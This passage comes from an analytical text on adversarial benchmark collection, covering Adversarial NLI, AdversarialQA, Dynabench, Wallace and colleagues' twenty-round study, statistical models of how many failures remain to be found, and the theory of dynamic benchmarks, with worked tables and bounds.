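The statement holds for the final version of each architecture, and scores fall from round to round for nine of the eleven versions. The two exceptions are the targets of rounds 1 and 2. The original BERT model, the round 1 target, scored 0.0 on round 1, 28.9 on round 2 and 28.8 on round 3. The round 2 target scored 19.3 on round 2 and 22.0 on round 3. Judged by the original BERT's scores alone, the benchmark would seem to have become easier after round 1.

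Chance is 33% on these sets, so the rebound does not indicate skill. BERT stayed about four points below chance on rounds 2 and 3, even though the writers were by then trying to fool RoBERTa. The two models probably rely on some of the same misleading patterns. The RoBERTa version trained on ordinary data did even worse, scoring 25.4% and 22.1%. The writers never targeted that version, but they did target closely related models.

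In each round, the target model scored lowest of all eleven versions. The effect of targeting is clearest in round 3, where BERT trained on the first two rounds scored 33.4 and the RoBERTa target, trained on the same two rounds and more, scored 20.4, although RoBERTa had led by 14 points on round 1. More training on earlier rounds did not improve RoBERTa's round 3 score, which went from 22.1 to 22.0 to 20.4 as the researchers added data. The writers had looked for sentences that the most heavily trained version still got wrong. Only training on round 3 itself brought a large gain.

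Williams and colleagues found a similar rebound in the target models' confidence in the correct label. On items that required outside facts or a judgement of what is plausible, the round 1 target gave the correct label an average probability of 0.12 in round 1, 0.31 in round 2 and 0.32 in round 3. A copy of the round 2 target gave it 0.66, 0.19 and 0.27.

XLNet gives the fairest comparison between rounds because no round used it to select items. Its score fell by 17 points from round 1 to round 2, but only by 2.4 from round 2 to round 3. With about 1,000 items in each evaluation set, a gap of 2.4 points could be due to chance. XLNet had also trained on about 17,000 items from round 1, 45,000 from round 2 and 100,000 from round 3, which should have helped it more on the later rounds. Round 2 was therefore clearly harder than round 1 for a model not used in selection. It is plausible that round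 3 was harder still, but this is much less certain.

The later sets also left little room for scores to fall. Nie and colleagues trained and tested a RoBERTa model on the written sentences alone, without the passages. It scored 49.7, 46.3 and 42.8 on the three rounds, well above the 33% expected from guessing, because the wording of a sentence was often enough to predict its label. Reading the passage added 24 points in round 1 but only about two in rounds 2 and 3. The researchers considered whether poor training data explained the low scores, but a RoBERTa model trained only on Adversarial NLI scored about 86% on MNLI, so they concluded that the later test sets were very difficult.

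### What else changed between the rounds

Better targets are not the only possible reason for the falling error rate in Adversarial NLI, because several other things changed between the rounds.

Round 2 changed both the model family and the training data. RoBERTa trained only on ordinary data scored 47.6 on the round 1 set, slightly above the 44.2 of a BERT model that had trained on round 1. Switching families thus helped at least as much as retraining did, though the round 1 items were chosen because BERT got them wrong, and some of RoBERTa's score would come from not repeating errors that BERT made by chance. The fall in the confirmed error rate from 18.33% to 8.07% reflects both changes together.

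The limit on tries went from five per passage in round 1 to ten in the later rounds, which inflates the rise in mean tries. If every attempt had a one-in-six chance of fooling the target, the mean would be 3.6 tries with a limit of five and 5.0 with a limit of ten, even with the same target. Longer sessions could also lower the fooling rate, since the extra attempts all go to passages on which the writer has already failed five times, but they also give the writer more practice.

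Pay rose as the rounds became harder. If higher pay made writers try harder, it would have raised the fooling rate and hidden some of the target models' progress.

The new text genres in round 3 make it hard to tell whether the writers were responding to the models or to the texts. Williams and colleagues sorted the development items by the reasoning they require. Items that depend on numbers, dates or ages made up 40.8% of round 1, 38.5% of round 2 and 20.3% of round 3. The change of genre could account for most of the drop, because Wikipedia articles tend to open with dates and five-sixths of the round 3 items came from other sources. Numerical items made up 39.7% of all Wikipedia items, compared with 17.2% for news, 10.5% for how-to guides and 3.5% for fiction. Writers may also have moved on to other tricks because target models trained on earlier rounds had learned to handle numbers,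 but the small decline between rounds 1 and 2, which used only Wikipedia, is within the range of chance.

The category covering negation, idioms, comparisons and simple cause and effect is better evidence that the writers adapted. It grew from 31.4% in round 1 to 41.2% in round 2, when the source was still Wikipedia.

Genre may also have affected the scores. The model targeted in round 3 gave the correct label an average probability of 0.55 on Wikipedia items and 0.22 to 0.26 on the other genres. However, the Wikipedia average covers all three rounds, including the two that the model had trained on, while the other genres come only from round 3, when writers were trying to fool that model.

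Models may also learn the habits of particular writers. Nie and colleagues kept some writers' work out of the training data and called the difference in scores negligible. But the models trained on all the training data scored three to five points lower on those writers' items than on the full test set, while RoBERTa trained on ordinary data scored about the same on both. A small part of the improvement on an old round after retraining may therefore come from familiarity with its writers.

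### The same task against three targets

*Beat the AI*, whose dataset is also known as AdversarialQA, avoids most of these complications because its three collections differed mainly in the strength of the target model. The targets were BiDAF, an older reading-comprehension model, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large. During collection, all three had been trained on SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia passages, but not on questions from the other collections. The passages always came from SQuAD, and writers always earned $2 per task. Writers marked the correct answer in the passage and beat the target if its answer overlapped too little with theirs.

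The researchers later trained new copies of all three models on SQuAD and all three collections combined. The table lists F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the official answer, for these models and for people.

| | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 27.0 | 29.2 | 27.4 |
| BERT | 71.0 | 62.2 | 54.2 |
| RoBERTa | 74.1 | 65.1 | 52.7 |
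| People | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

Questions written against stronger target models were much harder for BERT and RoBERTa and somewhat harder for people. BiDAF learned little from any of the three collections, and its score was about the same on all of them.

RoBERTa beat BERT by about three points on the first two sets, including the one written to defeat BERT, but trailed it by 1.5 points on the set written to defeat RoBERTa. This 1.5-point gap is somewhat larger than the typical variation of about one point between training runs, and it is in the same direction as the results on Adversarial NLI.

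Writers also asked different kinds of questions depending on the target model. In samples of 100, 11% of the questions written against BiDAF asked for a comparison, such as which of two people took office earlier. The share was 1% for BERT and 3% for RoBERTa. Writers probably used comparisons more against BiDAF because it was worse at them than the other two models. Bowman and Dahl's objection to filtering applies here too, since a test built only against BERT would barely cover comparisons.

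Phang and colleagues ran a smaller check on both datasets alongside their filtering experiments. They trained a range of models only on ordinary data, so none had seen questions from any round. On round 1 of Adversarial NLI, about half the models scored at chance and the stronger half did significantly better. On rounds 2 and 3, only the largest DeBERTa models scored above chance, while RoBERTa-Large, the targets' base model, scored markedly below it. This suggests that round 2 was harder than round 1 for strong outside models. The result is less informative about the weaker models, which already scored at chance on round 1. On AdversarialQA, all models scored lower as the target got stronger. Phang and colleagues declined to draw firm conclusions from so few datasets, in which only two of their models had served as targets.

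### Dynabench and the claim that it cannot saturate

Meta AI, then called Facebook AI, launched Dynabench, a public website for this method, in September 2020. People tried to fool current models in a browser, and other people checked the examples that succeeded. The site opened with four tasks: natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech. The inference task continued Adversarial NLI, the question answering task built on *Beat the AI*, and the hate speech task produced the four rounds of *Learning from the Worst*.

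Facebook AI's *Introducing a new, large-scale dynamic dataset* (2020) described its Adversarial NLI dataset as "impossible to saturate", because researchers could always add another round as models improved. Meta AI wrote at the launch of Dynabench that "the process cannot saturate", and Facebook AI's *Dynaboard* (2021) repeated that its evolving benchmarks would not saturate.

The claim applies only to the process of collecting new rounds. Once researchers publish a round, its questions are as fixed as SNLI's, and later models can master them. GPT-3 scored barely above chance on Adversarial NLI in 2020, but that result doesn't show how its successors would score. Nie and colleagues acknowledged that their benchmark might saturate quickly, in which case they would collect a new round.

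Adversarial collection can continue only while people can still find model failures in a reasonable number of attempts. In Adversarial NLI, writers needed about 5.5 attempts per confirmed failure in round 1 and 14.5 on Wikipedia passages in round 3. If only 1% of attempts produced a confirmed failure, they would need 100. Checking would also become less efficient. If another 8% of attempts still produced apparent failures that checkers rejected, checkers would discard eight of every nine apparent failures.

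Kiela and colleagues accepted that costs would probably rise with each round. They estimated that writing and checking an Adversarial NLI example cost close to $1.00, compared with about $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI, and argued that a longer useful life could offset the higher price. They also expected that ordinary crowdworkers would no longer be enough and that linguists skilled at finding models' weak points would become essential. Better writers could continue to produce examples that fool the models, but fooling rates from before and after the change would not be comparable.

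Fooling rates are hard to compare even within one task. Kiela and colleagues report a confirmed rate of 33.24% for the inference task over four rounds, while Nie and colleagues report 9.52% for the first three rounds, which supplied more than 99% of the examples. The two rates must have different denominators.

Kiela and colleagues answer the objection that scores on a changing benchmark are not comparable by saying that researchers already accept this in machine translation, where an annual competition uses a new test each year. That answers the practical worry, but measuring progress still requires scoring old and new models on the same items. The hate speech project did this with HateCheck, a separate collection of test cases, on which its successive target models improved from 60% to 95%. The researchers acknowledge in *Learning from the Worst* that HateCheck was not a fully independent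 test, because they had given the round 2 writers hints about weaknesses similar to those it covers.

Kiela and colleagues also concede that nobody can select questions against models that do not exist yet. As a partial remedy, they targeted several current architectures, hoping that together these would approximate future ones. A fourth round of the inference task, under way when they wrote, targeted two architectures. The platform later moved to MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, which reported more than 1,800 registered users and 500,000 contributed examples. People could clearly write enough questions to keep the process going, but two to four rounds per task were too few to show whether they would eventually stop finding questions that models got wrong. Wallace and colleagues studied this over twenty rounds.

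## Twenty rounds with and without model updates, 2021–2022

Wallace and colleagues ran twenty rounds of adversarial data collection with the same source texts throughout. They also collected equal amounts of data with a target model that never changed and with no target model, so they could separate the effect of updating the model from the effect of writing more questions. The three rounds of Adversarial NLI could not isolate the effect of updating the model because too much else changed between them.

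### Ten passages and three conditions

All the sentences in the experiment were about the same ten passages. In each of the three conditions, crowdworkers wrote 20 rounds of 550 sentences, for a total of 11,000 per condition, or about 1,100 per passage. If writers can run out of ways to fool a model, they should have come closer to running out here than in a three-round project with thousands of passages.

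The fooling rate fell only against the dynamic model. If the writers had run out of ideas or lost interest, it should have fallen against the static model too. Retraining stopped tricks that writers had already used from working on the dynamic model, while a trick that fooled the static model in round 1 still worked in round 20, after thousands more sentences.

The fall may also have happened because writers tried less hard, since those facing the dynamic target earned fewer bonuses as it improved. But the grammar of their sentences became more complex over the rounds, which suggests that they kept trying. Grammar did not become more complex when the target was static or absent. Wallace and colleagues also found that sentences written against the dynamic target were more difficult than those written without a model, had more varied words and grammar, and contained fewer giveaways that let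 a model guess the label.

### A model of discovery and repair

A simple calculation reproduces this pattern. Suppose that a model has a fixed list of failure types, such as misreading double negatives or miscounting years. In each round, the probers find a given type with probability p. If they find it, the builders repair the model and the type never comes back. The chance that a type survives t rounds is then

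P(survives t rounds) = (1 − p)^t

and the chance that probers find it in round t, having missed it in all the earlier ones, is p(1 − p)^(t − 1). Adding this up over all the types gives the expected number of finds in each round.

Suppose the model starts with 100 types: 50 that are easy to find, 30 that are harder and 20 that are rare. The chance of finding a given type in one round is p = 0.5 if it is easy, 0.1 if it is harder and 0.01 if it is rare. With 550 attempts per round, an easy type turns up about once in 800 attempts and a rare one about once in 55,000.

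| Round | Easy types found | Harder types found | Rare types found | All finds | Types left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 28.2 | 71.8 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 15.4 | 56.4 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 8.9 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 42.0 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 38.3 |

(Because of rounding, the last row does not quite add up.)

The number of failure types found per round drops by 87% between the first round and the fifth, but about 38 of the 100 types remain. Fewer than two of these are easy, about 18 are harder and 19 are rare. After 20 rounds, about 20 types would remain, 16 of them rare, and each round would find only about half a type on average. The arithmetic is similar to that of the 1,000-item filtering example, but here failures are removed from the model rather than items from the pool.

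A falling number of finds per round is therefore poor evidence that few failures remain. Suppose the 20 rare types are replaced with 200 even rarer ones (p = 0.001). The expected finds in the first five rounds are still 28.2, 15.4, 8.9, 5.5 and 3.7, so nobody could use them to tell the two models apart, but about 218 types are left after round 5.

Without repairs, the probers would meet an average of 28.2 types in every round, which matches the steady fooling rate against the static target. The number of new types would still fall from 28.2 to 15.4 and so on, as in the table, because more and more of their finds would be repeats. The fooling rate can therefore stay level while the probers find fewer new kinds of failure. Wallace and colleagues' fooling rates count all successful sentences, whether or not the trick is new.

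Real retraining may repair a failure only partly, fix related failures that nobody has found yet, or cause new ones. If each repair worked only half the time, round 5 would still bring 10.5 finds, and about 55 types would remain after it. The list of types is also a simplification, since one person might sort the same failures into 10 types and another into 50.

A newer experiment tested a model repeatedly without repairing it. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave 5,694 prompts from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, to the language model Qwen 2.5 7B. With five answers per prompt, 7.50% of the answers were unsafe, and 771 prompts produced at least one unsafe answer. A separate run collected 150 answers per prompt, 30 times as many. The share of unsafe answers was almost the same, at 7.54%, but about twice as many prompts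 (1,554) produced at least one unsafe answer.

Some of the extra prompts are probably on the list because of grading errors. An automated judge labelled the answers. When one of the researchers rescored 200 of them, about 19% of those labelled failures were acceptable. One wrongly flagged answer in 150 is enough to put a prompt on the list.

### The same pattern in software testing

Software engineers faced this problem decades earlier. *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software reliability* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) considers a large program in which testers fix every bug that a test reveals. A bug that causes a share E of tests to fail survives t tests with probability e^(−Et), which is nearly equal to (1 − E)^t when E is small.

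With a single bug, the chance that the next test fails would shrink exponentially. A bug that affects 1% of tests, for example, has a 50% chance of surviving 69 tests, 25% of surviving 138 and 12.5% of surviving 207. Large programs improve much more slowly. A review of the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems had found that the chance of failure on test t was about k/t, where k is a constant. Brady and colleagues explain this by the mix of bugs. If rare bugs are more numerous than common ones, so that the number of bugs with a failure share near E is proportional to k/E, the total failure rate is

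∫ E × (k/E) × e^(−Et) dE ≈ k/t

The E in the numerator cancels the E in the denominator, which leaves k times the integral of e^(−Et), or k/t. Under this rule, testers halve the failure rate by running as many new tests as they have already run. Going from 1,000 tests to 2,000 halves it, and halving it again takes another 2,000.

The table above shows the same slowdown. The number of finds nearly halves between rounds 1 and 2, when most are easy types, but falls by only a third between rounds 4 and 5.

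Brady and colleagues also report from their own experience that a debugging team quickly reaches diminishing returns, but a new tester who takes over the "finished" program often soon finds several important bugs. The first team had removed the bugs that its way of testing could find. The value of p therefore depends on the prober as much as on the model. Suppose new probers take over after round 5 in the example, and each rare type now has a 30% chance of being found instead of 1%. Round 6 would produce about eight finds, more than twice as many as round 5, even though the model had improved.

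New material, like new probers, can raise the fooling rate between rounds, as it did in the dialogue study and in round 3 of Adversarial NLI. A rise therefore does not necessarily mean that the newer model is worse.

### Estimating the chance that the next failure is new

The number of failures left may be unknowable, but there is a good way to estimate a different quantity, the chance that the next failure will be of a kind nobody has seen. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

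chance that the next find is new ≈ types seen exactly once / total number of finds

If checkers sort 200 confirmed failures into types, and 12 types contain a single failure each, the estimate is 12/200, or 6%.

This works because any of the 200 failures can be treated as if it had come last. Twelve of them are the only failure of their type, so 6% would have been new after the other 199, and the next failure should have about the same chance of being new. If each failure belongs to type i with probability q_i, the chance that the failure after n others is new is the sum of q_i(1 − q_i)^n over all types. The expected value of the estimate is the sum of q_i(1 − q_i)^(n − 1), which is almost the same and slightly larger.

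*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing, in which a program feeds generated inputs to software to find crashes. The fuzzer AFL ran for a week on an image-decoding library, and Böhme counted each distinct path through the library's code as a type. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had come up exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would follow a new path was about 7 in a million, or 1 in 142,000. After another 12 hours, the chance was about a tenth of that.

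The same data show that estimating the number of types left is much harder. At 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths. By a standard formula from ecology, this was an estimated 77.6% of the total, which left about 1,430 paths to find. By the end of the week, AFL had found only 448 more, yet the estimated number remaining had fallen to 16.

Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, warns against confusing how many new types a search *will* find with how many it *could* find. In both versions of the discovery example, round 6 should yield about 2.7 finds, but after round 5 one model has 38 failure types left to find and the other has 218.

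For some purposes, the chance of a new failure is the more useful figure. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, point out that ten bugs in an obscure menu affect fewer users than one bug on the sign-in screen. The Good–Turing estimate, which they describe as a conservative upper bound, is conservative only on average. When they simulated a program with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of the simulations.

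To use the estimate, benchmark builders would have to count how often each failure type repeats. If they record each type once and then repair it, every type has a count of one, and the formula gives 100% however thorough the search has been. Pooling rounds also inflates the estimate, though less severely, because a repaired type can no longer repeat. The estimate makes sense within a single round, while the target model stays the same, so builders would have to recalculate it after each retraining.

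It also assumes that the search method stays constant. People who see a model's answer after every attempt change how they search as they go, and so does AFL, which builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code. Böhme (2018) found that the estimates were still reasonably accurate for AFL. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the usual estimates are systematically and substantially too low for such fuzzers, because a fuzzer that learns from its results becomes more likely to hit a particular bug over time. To reach a given level of risk, an engineer might have to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude longer than estimated.

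Human probers could produce the same error. Broadwater and Broadwater give some idea of how much a search can gain from using its own results. Of the 4,923 prompts that Qwen had answered safely five times out of five, 16% produced an unsafe answer in the longer run. Among the tenth of these prompts most similar in meaning to prompts that had already failed, the share was 2.4 times as high. A prober who searches near old failures will find new ones faster than their earlier rate would suggest. Adaptation can also slow the discovery of new failures. In some automated question-writing loops, the search narrows to variations on a few tricks, so almost every find is a repeat and the estimate falls close to zero while large areas remain unsearched.

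### Training on one round and on twenty

Wallace and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether this process produces better training data. After each round, they used an expert-curated test set to compare models trained on the sentences collected so far in each condition. For the first four rounds, sentences written without a target gave the best results. By round 20, the data collected against the dynamic target did best, producing a model that scored 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. That model made 26% fewer errors than one trained on the sentences written without a target, which implies that the latter scored about 79%.

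The data also helped ALBERT, a different kind of language model from the one the writers had been trying to fool. But there was no clear gain on MNLI, or on HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on overlapping words. All the training sentences were about the same ten passages, so they were unlikely to teach a model much about other texts.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, studied a single round more closely. They randomly assigned 741 crowdworkers to write reading-comprehension questions while trying to fool BERT, while trying to fool ELECTRA (a slightly stronger model), or with no model. All three groups worked from the same pool of 10,000 short Wikipedia passages, and workers wrote five questions on each passage they saw. Workers earned 75 cents per passage, and those trying to fool a model earned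 another 15 cents for each question that succeeded.

The researchers then built training sets of equal size. For example, if three of the five questions on a passage fooled BERT, one set included those three, another three picked at random from the same five, and a third three picked at random from the questions written without a model. Comparing the sets separates the effect of *trying* to fool a model from the effect of *succeeding*. The table shows the percentage of RoBERTa's answers that were exactly correct after training on each set of about 11,300 questions.

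| Test set | Questions that fooled BERT | Random questions from the same writers | Questions written without a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beat the AI*, written against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| DROP (reasoning about numbers) | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA (news articles) | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| SearchQA (quiz questions) | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |

Training on adversarial questions helped on tests that were themselves built by fooling models, such as DROP. On most others, ordinary questions worked better. When the researchers trained BERT instead, ordinary questions gave significantly better results than adversarial ones on 9 of 12 outside datasets. Mixing the new questions with 23,100 existing ones narrowed the gap on some datasets but did not remove it.

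The most informative result is in the middle column, where models trained on the random selections usually scored higher than models trained on questions that had fooled BERT, on the outside datasets and often on the adversarial ones too. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. Keeping only the successful questions seems to narrow a training set without making it more useful.

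The wording of the questions shows this narrowing. In three sets of 1,130 questions each, "when" began 148 of the questions written without a model, 103 of a random sample from writers trying to fool BERT, and 50 of the questions that fooled it. Because the researchers assigned writers at random, the drop from 148 to 103 can be attributed to writers avoiding questions that BERT answered well. The further drop to 50 comes from selection, because their "when" questions often failed to fool BERT.

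Ordinary data was better at the start in both experiments. Dynamic data later did better in Wallace and colleagues' experiment, but quantity alone probably does not explain this, since Kaushik and colleagues collected as many training questions in one round as Wallace and colleagues did in twenty. Variety is a more likely reason, because each retrained target pushes writers towards kinds of question they have not yet tried, while an unchanging target keeps rewarding the same few kinds. However, the experiments used different tasks and tests, and Kaushik and colleagues never retrained their targets to see whether the result would change.

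## Mathematical limits on repeated rounds, 2022–2023

Wallace and colleagues stopped after twenty rounds because their models' scores on held-out sentences had begun to level off. More rounds might have brought further gains, or the method itself might have a limit. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) proved in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* that three rounds can cut the error of trained models substantially, but that in some cases the error never reaches zero, however many rounds follow.

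### The setup

The theory concerns classifiers, which are models that sort items into classes, such as sentences that follow from a passage and sentences that do not. Every possible item has a fixed frequency, and a classifier's error is the share of items it gets wrong when they turn up at those frequencies. Training is imperfect, so whatever data the builders supply, the resulting classifier may get up to a share ε (epsilon) of that data wrong. Each round has three steps:

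1. The builders train a new classifier on the current data.
2. Probers collect its errors. The theory assumes that they do this perfectly and return a fair sample of everything the classifier gets wrong.
3. The builders mix equal parts of the starting data, the new errors and the errors from each earlier round. This mixture is the data for the next round.

At the end, all the classifiers label each item by majority vote. The aim is to bring the vote's error well below ε, because even a classifier with 5% error could get every item of some rare but important kind wrong.

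### Why three rounds help

Suppose first that training is perfect, so ε is zero. The starting data may still lack some kinds of items, and the first classifier can fail on those. The second trains on the first one's errors and gets them all right. The third correctly classifies every item that either of the others got wrong. No two classifiers can fail on the same item, so the majority is always correct.

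The guarantee is weaker for the newest classifier alone. With perfect training, at most 20 classifiers in the sequence can have an error above 5%, because each of them reveals new failures on at least 5% of all items, and all later classifiers classify those items correctly.

Now let ε be 0.05, and let the starting data have the right frequencies. The first classifier is wrong on at most 5% of items. The second trains on a mixture that is half starting data and half errors of the first. It gets at most 5% of the mixture wrong, so it can be wrong on at most 10% of either half. The third trains on three equal parts and can be wrong on at most 15% of any one of them. These limits also restrict how often two classifiers miss the same item:

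- first and second: 5% × 10% = 0.5%
- first and third: 5% × 15% = 0.75%
- second and third: 10% × 15% = 1.5%

The vote fails only where at least two classifiers fail, so its error is at most the sum of the rates at which each pair fails together. That sum is 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε², or 2.75% when ε is 5%. The bound depends on ε² because each classifier has trained on its predecessors' errors and repeats only a small share of them, and those errors were already a small share of all examples.

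The ceiling of 11ε² is higher than necessary, because the second classifier cannot be wrong on 10% of both halves at once. It guarantees an improvement on the first classifier only if ε is below 1/11, or about 9%. Unrepresentative starting data raise the ceiling by 8εd, where d is the largest possible gap between how often two classifiers disagree on the starting data and how often they disagree on the real items. If ε and d are both 0.05, the ceiling rises from 2.75% to 4.75%.

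### A case that no number of rounds can fix

Shirali and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, the vote's error is at least ε²/8 after any number of rounds, however the builders weight the rounds or the votes. When ε is 0.05, this minimum is one item in 3,200.

Their proof constructs such a case. With 3,200 equally common items and 40 rounds, each classifier misses 39 items that no other classifier misses and one item that they all miss. Each is wrong on 40 of the 3,200 starting items, or 1.25%, and on one of the 40 items in every earlier set of errors, or 2.5%. Its error on any mixture of these is therefore below 5%, so it satisfies the training requirement. The probers report the shared item in every round, but it never makes up more than 2.5% of the data, so the next classifier can still miss it.

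After 40 rounds, the classifiers can start to repeat earlier ones. The 41st trains on a mixture of 41 equal parts, only one of which consists of the first classifier's errors. An exact copy of the first classifier would get that part entirely wrong, but its error on the full mixture would be about 4.8%, which is still allowed. The sequence can continue this way forever, and no vote among its members will get the shared item right.

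Shirali and colleagues identify the cause as a form of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model tends to lose old abilities when it trains on new data. The 5% allowance applies to the whole mixture, and every older part's share of it shrinks with each round. By the 20th classifier, there are 20 parts of 5% each, so a classifier could fail one completely, get everything else right and stay within the allowance. The failed part could be the starting data, which contain the ordinary items. Bowman and Dahl similarly worried that searching for failures leaves tests with too few items that cover ordinary skills.

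A different way of weighting the data would get round the example. In boosting, an older machine-learning technique, an item gains weight each time the classifiers get it wrong, so an item that all of them miss soon dominates the data. The theorem lets the builders reweight whole rounds but not single items. With boosting, the vote's error after t rounds is at most

e^(−(1 − 2ε)²t / 2)

which for ε = 0.05 is 1.7% after 10 rounds and 0.03% after 20. Shirali and colleagues consider this impractical for a benchmark. The builders would have to calculate weights over all possible items, and draw samples at the items' true frequencies, which may be unknown.

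### Simulated rounds

To test whether the worst case was too contrived to occur, Shirali and colleagues simulated rounds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on 50,000 items from SNLI. For each dataset they trained a base model and kept only the items it answered correctly, so they knew that an error-free classifier existed. In every round they trained a new network and gave more weight to the items it missed, instead of having people write new ones.

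The experiment ran 100 times on CIFAR-10 and 50 times on SNLI, for 20 rounds or more. On both datasets, the vote's error levelled off above zero.

The runs also partly resembled the constructed example, in which the vote misses exactly the items that two classifiers both miss. Shirali and colleagues measured how closely each run matched this pattern early on. Runs that matched it more closely tended to end with a higher error, with a correlation of 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 0.68 on SNLI. The vote's error at that stage did not significantly predict its final error. This fits poorly with their conclusion, drawn from the steady spread between runs, that good runs stay good and bad runs stay bad.

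The simulated networks had only 40,000 and 120,000 parameters, and the researchers measured errors on the items the networks had trained on. The simulations therefore show that small networks can keep failing to fit a fixed set of items, but they are weaker evidence about large language models or newly written questions.

### A nested design

More rounds can help if the builders organise them differently. Shirali and colleagues propose a nested design in which the builders run three rounds and combine the three classifiers by vote. Probers then look for errors in the combined classifier, and the builders add them to the starting data for another three rounds. They do this once more, and a final vote combines the three earlier votes. The error is then of order ε³ instead of ε². A further theorem shows that, in the worst case, the second layer cannot square the error again to reach ε⁴.

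The proofs give an upper bound on the vote's error and a lower bound on its worst-case error. The table assumes representative starting data.

| | ε = 5% | ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Three rounds, ceiling (11ε²) | 2.75% | 0.11% |
| Any number of simple rounds, floor (ε²/8) | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| Nested design, ceiling (543ε³) | 6.8% | 0.05% |
| Nested design, floor (ε³/2) | 0.006% | 0.00005% |

At ε = 5%, the nested ceiling is higher than the error of the first classifier alone, so it does not guarantee any improvement. The nested ceiling is lower than the ceiling for three simple rounds only when ε is below about 2%. The nested design is provably better in the worst case once its ceiling falls below the floor for simple rounds, which requires ε to be below about 0.02%. The actual errors may be far lower than these ceilings, but the proof does not establish that.

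For the simple design, Shirali and colleagues conclude that there is no provable benefit beyond three rounds. This is correct for the order of the error, but because of the constants, the upper bound is 88 times the lower bound at any ε. Further rounds could greatly reduce the worst-case error within that range, but the theorems don't establish whether they do.

The nested design also takes more rounds of searching. It needs nine, and adding a third layer would raise that to 27, while the longest project Shirali and colleagues knew of had 20 rounds.

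### What the theorems do not cover

The theorems bound the worst-case error of classifiers trained on the collected data, on items whose frequencies never change. An outside model's score on each new round's set is a different quantity, and it could fall for many rounds while the trained classifiers' error stayed level, or the reverse.

The theory also keeps ε the same in every round. In practice, builders often switch to a better kind of model, as the Adversarial NLI team did when it replaced BERT with RoBERTa, and a better model can have a smaller ε. Assuming perfect probers strengthens the negative result, because even they cannot prevent the stall, but it makes the positive result less certain, because real probers find some failures much more easily than others and do not return a fair sample.

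Wallace and colleagues' gains continued well beyond the third round, but this does not contradict the theorem, which concerns worst cases. They also scored one newly trained model at a time, whereas the theory uses a vote. Shirali and colleagues present their results as a causal explanation for stalls in real projects, but the error rates do not match well here. Wallace and colleagues' best model still got 15.6% of the test items wrong. If ε were that large, the ceiling for three rounds would be 27%, which guarantees no improvement, and the floor would be 0.3%. A plateau near 15% is compatible with the theory, but the proven floor is far too low to explain it.

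### Random labels

So far, every item had a correct label that a good enough classifier could learn. Shirali and colleagues next suppose that a share δ (delta) of the items has random labels, for example because annotators disagree. With two possible labels, any classifier is wrong on half of these items on average. In this part of the theory, ε counts only the avoidable errors.

Suppose that 5% of items have random labels and ε is 1%. The first classifier's errors on the randomly labelled items make up 2.5% of all items, and its avoidable errors add at most 1%. At least 71% of the failures the probers collect therefore have random labels. When the builders mix these failures in equal parts with the starting data, the share of randomly labelled items rises from 5% to at least 38% in a single round.

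More generally, the theorem shows that if δ is larger than ε, random items make up at least a fixed share of the data for a number of rounds proportional to δ/ε. The guarantee weakens in later rounds, because later classifiers may forget ordinary items and so add genuine errors to the data. Classifiers trained on this mixture become less sensitive to the correctly labelled items and can do unexpectedly badly on them.

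Adversarial filtering produced a similar pattern in real data. When the target model was stronger, annotators agreed less on the test items that remained. Phang and colleagues considered filtering with several models at once, which might be fairer to each model. They point out that this would not solve the problem of disputed items, because those built up with every target model they tried.

### Wrong answer keys

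Unlike random labels, wrong answer keys count against a correct model every time. The earlier example with 3% wrong keys left out checking. To include it, let w be the share of wrong keys in the pool, m the share of those that get past the checkers, and f the share of valid items that the target fails. If every wrong key counts as a model failure and the checkers reject no valid items, then

share of wrong keys among kept items = wm / (wm + (1 − w)f)

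The table uses a pool in which 5% of items have wrong keys.

| Valid items the target solves | Wrong keys among kept items, no checking | Wrong keys among kept items, checkers catch four in five |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 90% | 34% | 10% |
| 98% | 72% | 34% |
| 99.5% | 91% | 68% |

In the 90% row, for example, 5 of every 100 items have wrong keys and the target fails 9.5 of the other 95, so wrong keys account for 5 of the 14.5 apparent failures.

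When checkers catch four in five wrong keys, the share at 98% falls to 34%, the same as at 90% without checking. The improvement from 90% to 98% cancels the checkers' benefit because it cuts genuine failures to a fifth. To keep the share constant, the checkers have to improve as fast as the target. They must also examine more of what the probers submit. Wallace and colleagues' checkers discarded 37% of the sentences written against the dynamic target and 30% of those written without a target.

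A later model that answers every valid item correctly would score 66% on unchecked items collected against the 90% target and 28% on those collected against the 98% target. The second set would seem much harder for this model, even though it answered every valid item correctly in both. With four options per question, the model would beat random guessing by less than three points on the second set.

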